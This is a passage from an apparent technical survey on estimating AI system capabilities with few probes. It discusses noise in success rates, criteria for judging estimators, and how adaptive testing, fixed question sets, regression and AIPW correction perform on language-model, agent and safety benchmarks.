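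Running each task repeatedly can show whether a 50% success rate comes from random results on each task or from a mixture of tasks that the system always passes and tasks that it always fails. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring one task's success rate with a 95% margin of ±ε takes about 0.96/ε² runs, which is 96 runs for a margin of ten percentage points and 384 for five. They used 100 runs per question after finding that more runs rarely changed the comparison between methods.

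Noise in these measured rates also makes a capability model look worse than it is. If a task's true success rate is 50% and the evaluator measures it with 25 runs, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.01. Yang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting f(1 − f)/(k − 1) from each squared error, where f is the observed success rate over k runs.

### How to judge an estimator

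Some methods estimate only a system's average performance, and researchers judge them by repeating the whole procedure and comparing the estimates with a known answer. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) argues that the two usual measures, root-mean-square error (RMSE) and significance tests, are misleading. RMSE combines bias, the error that remains after averaging over repetitions, with the spread between repetitions. A significance test checks whether the bias is too large to be due to chance. As the spread shrinks, the test detects smaller biases, so it can reject an estimator for an error too small to matter in practice.

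One study compared an active method with random sampling on ten datasets, at three budgets, with 100 repetitions each. In 22 of the 30 comparisons, the better method by RMSE was different from the better method by the significance test. On the ImageNet image collection with 60 labels, the active method had an RMSE of 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 for random sampling. But the spread of its estimates was only about 0.1 points, so nearly all of its error was bias, and using 80 labels did not reduce it. A likely source of this bias is the method's priors, which are based on the classifier's own confidence.

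Zhu and colleagues propose choosing a tolerance ε in advance and accepting an estimator if

|bias| + t · s/√N < ε,

where s is the spread, N is the number of repetitions and t is about 1.66 for 100 repetitions. This is better than demanding a bias of exactly zero. However, the condition concerns the average of N estimates, and a user will normally have just one. Random sampling on ImageNet would pass with a tolerance of one point, because 1.66 × 4.9/10 is 0.8, although a typical single estimate is off by about five points.

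The paper's automatic rule makes this worse. It sets ε to a margin δ plus t · s/√N. The same term appears on the left side of the inequality, so the two cancel and an estimator passes whenever |bias| < δ, regardless of its spread.

For someone who will run the procedure once, the share of repetitions whose error is within their tolerance is more useful, and which estimator is better depends on that tolerance. If random sampling's errors on ImageNet are roughly normal, its estimate is within five points of the truth 69% of the time and within three points 46% of the time. The active method's estimate is almost always within five points but almost never within three.

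### The extra probes a check needs

Checking calibration can easily take more trials than learning the capability model did. An evaluator needs about 80 trials to measure, to within ten percentage points, the success rate on tasks with a predicted 70% chance of success. Checking five levels of predicted probability this way takes roughly 300 to 500 trials, with more needed the closer the levels are to 50%. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number. Each trial should use a different task, because repeating a few tasks would reveal more about those tasks than about the model's predictions in general.

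Checking for one specific fault takes fewer probes. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of success for a group of tasks, and the user wants to know if the true success rate is as low as 80%. About 70 probes give an 80% chance of detecting a rate that low, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is far harder to check because each repetition of the evaluation provides only one interval. Distinguishing 92.5% coverage from 95% with the same error rates takes about 540 complete evaluations. This is practical only in simulation, or by drawing many small samples from a benchmark that someone has already run in full.

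An evaluator with fifty robot runs in total can still look for gross errors. If fifty held-out tasks each have a predicted success rate of 70%, between 29 and 41 successes would be unsurprising, while a robot with a true rate of 50% would average 25. With twenty held-out tasks, the unsurprising range would be about 10 to 18 successes, so the check would reveal only severe overconfidence. The check also compares only totals, so overestimates on some tasks can cancel out underestimates on others.

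Evaluators don't need a separate test set if they record the predicted probability before each probe and score it afterwards. Each result then tests the model before the model is updated on it. If the evaluator chose the probes adaptively, these scores measure the model's calibration on unusually informative tasks, so the evaluator should also include some randomly chosen tasks and score them separately.

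## How many probes are saved, and for which systems

Claims about saved probes usually compare a short test with a full benchmark, but a fairer comparison is with a random sample that gives the same precision. A random sample of 100 questions from a benchmark of 10,000 already saves 99% of the probes, and its standard error is at most five percentage points however large the benchmark is.

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 38 language models on an unpublished bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese examination for medical students. Each model then took a separate adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive tests used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours. Ability estimates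 from the adaptive tests and the full bank had a correlation of 0.988. In the paper's simulations, an adaptive test needed 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316 and a random sample needed 89, so adaptive choice saved about 35% of the questions. The rest of the saving relative to the full bank came from accepting a less precise estimate.

Adaptive selection had little room to save questions on this bank because the questions were similar in difficulty and discrimination, so few were much more informative than the others. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while the best models had abilities above 2. Those models needed up to 73 questions, compared with 23 for some weaker ones.

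The paper also reports that the adaptive tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.3, because 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs in the full ranking differ in ability by 0.05 or less. With independent errors of 0.3, an adaptive test would order such a pair correctly at most 55% of the time. Repeating the comparison with other models would be unlikely to produce another exact match.

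Zheng and colleagues ran their adaptive tests live, whereas most studies replay recorded answers. In a replay, researchers run every question once, then work out what result a short test would have given. They can compare thousands of short tests this way without running the system again, but each short test uses the same answers as the full score. Suppose a system answers a tenth of the questions in a 519-question benchmark at random, with a 50% chance of being right on each, and its other answers never change. Two full runs would then differ by about 0.8 percentage points on average, and a replay leaves out this source of error.

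### A production agent over 52 days

She and Lin replayed 574 runs of Meta's data-analysis agent, which developers kept changing during the 52-day study. They estimated the properties of the 519 questions from the 287 runs in the first 28 days, then tested each method on the 287 later runs. Splitting the runs by time makes the test realistic, because an evaluator can learn only from past runs. The table gives the average error in the estimated full score, in percentage points.

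| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed set | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The fixed set contains questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, and its column uses the blended score described in the section on ability. A fixed set of 200 questions was about as accurate as a random sample of 260. The adaptive test with several abilities saved more, matching the accuracy of a random sample of 100 with fewer than 50 questions and one of 200 with about 120.

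With 50 questions or fewer, the adaptive test with one ability did worse than random sampling. This is probably because every choice of question and every prediction depends on a single ability estimate, which the first few answers can skew. All the methods become accurate when they run most of the benchmark, because few questions are left to predict.

She and Lin also tried caching, which skips questions whose results rarely changed over the previous week and reuses the usual result. In its most aggressive setting, caching ran only 20% of the questions, with an average error of 7.36 points. It still ranked the runs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. This may be because caching counts a question that the agent passes 75% of the time as a certain pass, which raises every run's estimated score by a similar amount and mostly preserves their order.

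### Why Meta used fixed questions

Although the adaptive test with several abilities was the most accurate, Meta deployed fixed sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Its evaluation system runs many questions at once, but in an adaptive test each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. If each question took five minutes, 200 questions in sequence would take almost 17 hours, while the full benchmark takes about three. With fixed sets, users also know the workload in advance and can choose a larger set if they want more accuracy.

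Giving every version of the agent the same questions also lets developers see which results changed, and it makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two versions each pass about 70% of a large benchmark but get different results on 10% of the questions. If both answer the same 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 2.2 points. With two separate random samples of 200, it is about 4.6 points, and matching the shared set's precision would take samples roughly four times as large. She and Lin did not measure how often a fixed set would miss a harmful change, which may matter more to developers than the average error.

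The fixed set transferred well overall to five other families of agents, but the results were uneven. Across all 299 runs, it had a lower average error than random sampling at 11 of 12 test lengths. With 100 questions, its error in the largest family was 2.30 points, compared with 3.01 for random sampling, but in a family with 34 runs its error was 3.55 points, compared with 3.32.

Rankings within a family were sometimes much worse than the pooled figures suggest. With 200 questions, the rank correlation was about 0.96 across all five families together, but within one family of 51 runs it was only 0.51, compared with 0.62 for random sampling. Much of the pooled agreement probably came from large differences between families, which are easier to detect than differences between versions of one agent. This transfer test included only the fixed sets, so it is unknown whether the adaptive test's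 advantage would also carry over.

### Adaptive tests on public benchmarks

Hofmann and colleagues designed Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method, to follow a language model during its initial training. They took between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six models and replayed those versions' answers to six benchmarks. The models were small or old by late-2026 standards, and the largest had 65 billion parameters.

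To separate the effect of scoring from the effect of choosing questions, Hofmann and colleagues used three methods to predict how models would rank on a different benchmark for the same skill. With 100 questions, the predicted ranks were off by 16.9 places using accuracy on random questions, 10.6 using an ability estimate from random questions, and 8.7 using an ability estimate from adaptively chosen questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighting answers by the difficulty and discrimination of the questions.

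Adaptive choice mattered more for the stability of the training curve. Hofmann and colleagues added up the sizes of the score's changes between successive saved versions of the model and divided the total by the overall change. With 100 questions, this measure of instability was 19.8 for accuracy on random questions, 17.8 for the ability estimate from random questions and 6.1 for the adaptive test. Ten adaptive questions gave about as stable a curve as 500 random ones. The adaptive tests also included fewer mislabelled questions. A set of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled ones when chosen at random and 0.01 when chosen adaptively.

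Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the properties of the questions from the rest, and compared the ranking from a short test with the ranking from the full benchmark. The table shows how many adaptively chosen questions gave a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for a random sample of the same size.

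| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Adaptive questions for 0.90 | Random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

On SafetyBench, the adaptive test was ahead of a random sample at 19 questions but hardly improved after that. The random sample reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000. One possible cause is that only 19 models were left for estimating two parameters for each of 11,435 questions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the adaptive test worked on WMDP with equally few models.

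Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between questions, since an adaptive test gains most when a few questions are much more informative than the rest. This variation was an unreliable guide in their data. It was lowest for SimpleSafetyTests and nearly the highest for SafetyBench, yet the adaptive test did clearly better than random sampling on SimpleSafetyTests.

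A correlation of 0.90 is also a loose standard for ten models, because a ranking with one model three places out of position still scores 0.93. A ranking also does not show how often a model behaves harmfully. Even if a model responded safely to six randomly chosen prompts, the upper 95% bound on its rate of unsafe responses would be 39%. Six prompts may be enough to rank models roughly by safety, but not to decide whether any is safe enough to release.

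The largest of these studies, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used more than 3,000 models. It stopped each test when the ability estimate was precise enough, then converted that estimate into an estimated benchmark score. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, 41 adaptive questions gave an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the errors were 2.3 points with 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 with 100 random ones. The adaptive tests thus needed roughly half as many questions as random sampling for similar accuracy. The paper's headline saving of up to 90% is relative to the full benchmarks.

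### Regression on earlier results

Unlike ability models, the method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* doesn't assume a particular formula for the chance of success. The evaluator picks a small set of questions and uses the source systems to learn how the answers to those questions predict the full score.

At each step, the paper's selection rule adds the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Relevance is the information, in bits, that a question's result provides about the full score. Redundancy is the average information that result provides about the results of the questions already chosen.

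Suppose there are eight source systems. The best four pass question 1, the same four pass question 2, and only the best two pass question 3. After choosing question 1, the evaluator gains nothing from question 2, which has a relevance of 1 bit and a redundancy of 1 bit, a ratio of 1. Question 3 has a relevance of 0.81 bits and a redundancy of 0.31 bits, so the rule picks it for its higher ratio of 2.6. Question 3 separates the best two systems from the next two, which question 1 cannot do.

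Ridge regression then gives each chosen question a weight. It minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is needed because there are often more questions than source systems. The kernel version also includes terms for pairs of questions, so passing both questions in a pair can count for more or less than the sum of passing each one.

With 30 source systems and 10% of the questions from seven benchmarks, this combination had an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 1.85 for a fixed set built with an ability model and 2.80 for a random sample. With only 15 source systems, the ability model did better because the selection rule did not reliably pick informative questions. The regression step also improved predictions from question sets chosen by older methods.

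### Systems stronger than their sources

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* also tested the methods on the top 30% of models, using weaker systems as the source systems. The table shows the average error in percentage points for predictions made from 30 source systems and 10% of the questions.

| Method | Sources similar to targets | Sources from the weakest 70% | Sources from the weakest 50% |
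|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions with kernel regression | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 |
| Fixed set with an ability model | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Random sample | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| Random sample with correction (AIPW) | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 |

The regression went from best to worst because it had learned only how weaker systems behave. Suppose every source system scored between 20% and 50% on the full benchmark, and those near 50% passed nearly all the chosen questions. A new system that would score 80% also passes nearly all of them, so the regression predicts a score of about 50%. The chosen questions, which were of medium difficulty for the source systems, are too easy to show how much better the new one is. A random sample avoids this error because its average does not depend on the source systems.

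The regression's predictions suffered much less when a system came from an unfamiliar developer than when its ability was unlike that of the source systems. When the researchers held out a whole family of models, such as Google's or Meta's, and drew the source systems from the full range of ability, the average error stayed at about 1.5 points.

The correction in the last row of the table is called augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it for stronger systems in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. The evaluator runs the new system on n random questions out of N. A regression then learns, from those n answers, to predict the new system's result on any question from the source systems' results on it. The estimate is

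score = observed average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on unseen questions − average prediction on observed questions).

Suppose a system passes 70 of 100 questions drawn from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 68% on the observed questions and 62% on the other 900, which suggests the sample was easier than the benchmark. The corrected score is 70 + 0.9 × (62 − 68) = 64.6%.

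AIPW remains reliable because it uses the regression's predictions only through the difference between two averages. If the regression underestimates a strong system by 20 points on every question, the error cancels. Poor predictions can add some noise, but they do not bias the estimate towards the scores of the weaker systems.

The benefit was modest, however. Because the error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, AIPW's advantage over random sampling was equivalent to saving about 28% of the questions when the sources were similar to the targets. The saving fell to about 14% when the sources came from the weakest half, and the 95% intervals of the two methods overlapped. Zhang and colleagues' correction is a reasonable default when source results are available, but it is unlikely to replace most of the probes.

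Adaptive tests have a related limit, because the ability model cannot estimate how hard a question is if no source system answered it correctly. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such questions receive the same maximum difficulty, and that a test of a stronger model will quickly reach them. They recommend refitting the ability model regularly with newer systems. On ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues estimated the properties of the questions from models released before May 2024 and then tested later models. The average error in the score rose from about 3.3 points to 4.4. This is a much smaller loss than the regression's, but the test was also easier, because later models are not always stronger.

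Zheng and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students, so they needed no source systems. These estimates do not go out of date when a new model appears, but they may not match how hard the questions are for models. A question bank written for students may also contain too few questions hard enough for the strongest models.

### Evidence that someone else chose

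An evaluator may also inherit a record of probes that another person or program chose. Geng's experiments with hidden programs, formal languages and equations tested how useful such a record is to a language model. After seeing ten random examples, GPT-4o did better if it could choose up to 50 more inputs. With random examples alone, its descriptions stopped improving after about ten, although Bayesian algorithms kept learning from the same examples.

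A second copy of GPT-4o, given the examples that the first had chosen, did worse than the first on all three kinds of problem. The chosen examples were not consistently more informative for the Bayesian algorithms either. Part of the benefit of choosing examples therefore went only to the copy that chose them. Each input tested a hypothesis that the first copy was considering at the time, and the second copy may have been considering different ones.

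The second copy also did not see the first one's written analysis, so some of the difference may come from writing down and revising hypotheses rather than from choosing the inputs. The hidden systems were simple and deterministic, unlike most AI systems.

This affects people and language models that read a record and form their own view of it, but not a program that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed ability model, because the program's posterior is the same whoever chose the probes. An evaluator can make a record more useful to a person or a language model by noting the hypothesis behind each probe.

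### Systems that change after the assessment

When developers update an AI system, or when it continues to learn in use, the evaluator can start again or try to save probes by reusing the old capability model.

Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) developed an early method for symbolic models in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*. The evaluator starts with the old rules and a few observations of the changed system. The method finds the parts of the rules that the observations contradict or make doubtful, and queries the system only about those parts. If an updated robot drives as before but fails to pick up cans, the evaluator can keep the rule for driving and test only the rule for picking up cans.

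This saves many queries when a change is small, but it can miss changes that the observations do not show. For example, owners who always charge their robot before it cleans will not notice if an update lets it clean with a flat battery. Randomly probing a few capabilities that seem unchanged gives some protection against this.

Statistical models can reuse old results by giving them less weight than new ones. Suppose a robot cleared a table in 80 of 100 trials before an update and in 2 of 10 trials after it. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is 74% if the old trials count in full, 50% if each counts as a tenth of a new trial, and 25% if they are ignored. Here the evaluator should drop the old results, because if the success rate were still 80%, the chance of two or fewer successes in ten trials would be less than 1 in 10,000. A partial weight makes more sense when the new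 results are compatible with the old rate.

For benchmark methods, question difficulties can also go out of date. She and Lin's fixed sets still worked on runs up to 24 days after the last run used to build them. She and Lin also varied how much history they used, from four weeks (287 runs) to one day (14 runs). With 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points with four weeks of history and 1.41 with one day.

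All these periods ended on the same day, so the comparison shows how little history was enough, but not how quickly that history goes out of date. The agent was also fairly mature and changed little from day to day. She and Lin recommend rebuilding the set after any major change to the agent's models, prompts or tools, and running the full benchmark from time to time to measure the error. The full runs would also show whether developers had improved the agent only on the questions in the fixed set.

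### Choosing between random, fixed and adaptive probes

The best choice depends mainly on what results already exist and how often the evaluator will repeat the test.

| Situation | Probes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single assessment, with no results from similar systems | Random | There is nothing from which to learn the difficulty of the tasks |
| A system that is probably stronger than all earlier ones | Random, with AIPW if there are source systems | The estimate does not assume that the new system behaves like weaker ones |
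| Frequent tests of successive versions | Fixed | Shared questions make changes easier to detect, and all of them can run at once |
| Costly probes that must run one at a time, with many similar source systems | Adaptive, with several abilities | Each answer can save several later probes |
| Behaviour that appears only after particular sequences of orders | Adaptive, with a symbolic model | Random orders seldom reach the situations that matter |

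In the last case the savings can be far larger than on question-and-answer benchmarks. With one block-stacking agent, random probing needed 19 times as many executions as PCML.

The answers used to build a fixed or adaptive test also count against the number it saves. Fourteen full runs of Meta's benchmark require 7,266 answers. The fixed set of 200 questions that She and Lin built from those runs was about as accurate as a random sample of 260, so it saves 60 answers per test. An evaluator who made the full runs only to build the set would need about 120 later tests to save as many answers as the runs used. Meta already had the runs and performs tens of thousands of evaluations, so it benefited immediately. A household with one robot and fifty trials would do better with random probes, spread over the kinds of task it cares about.
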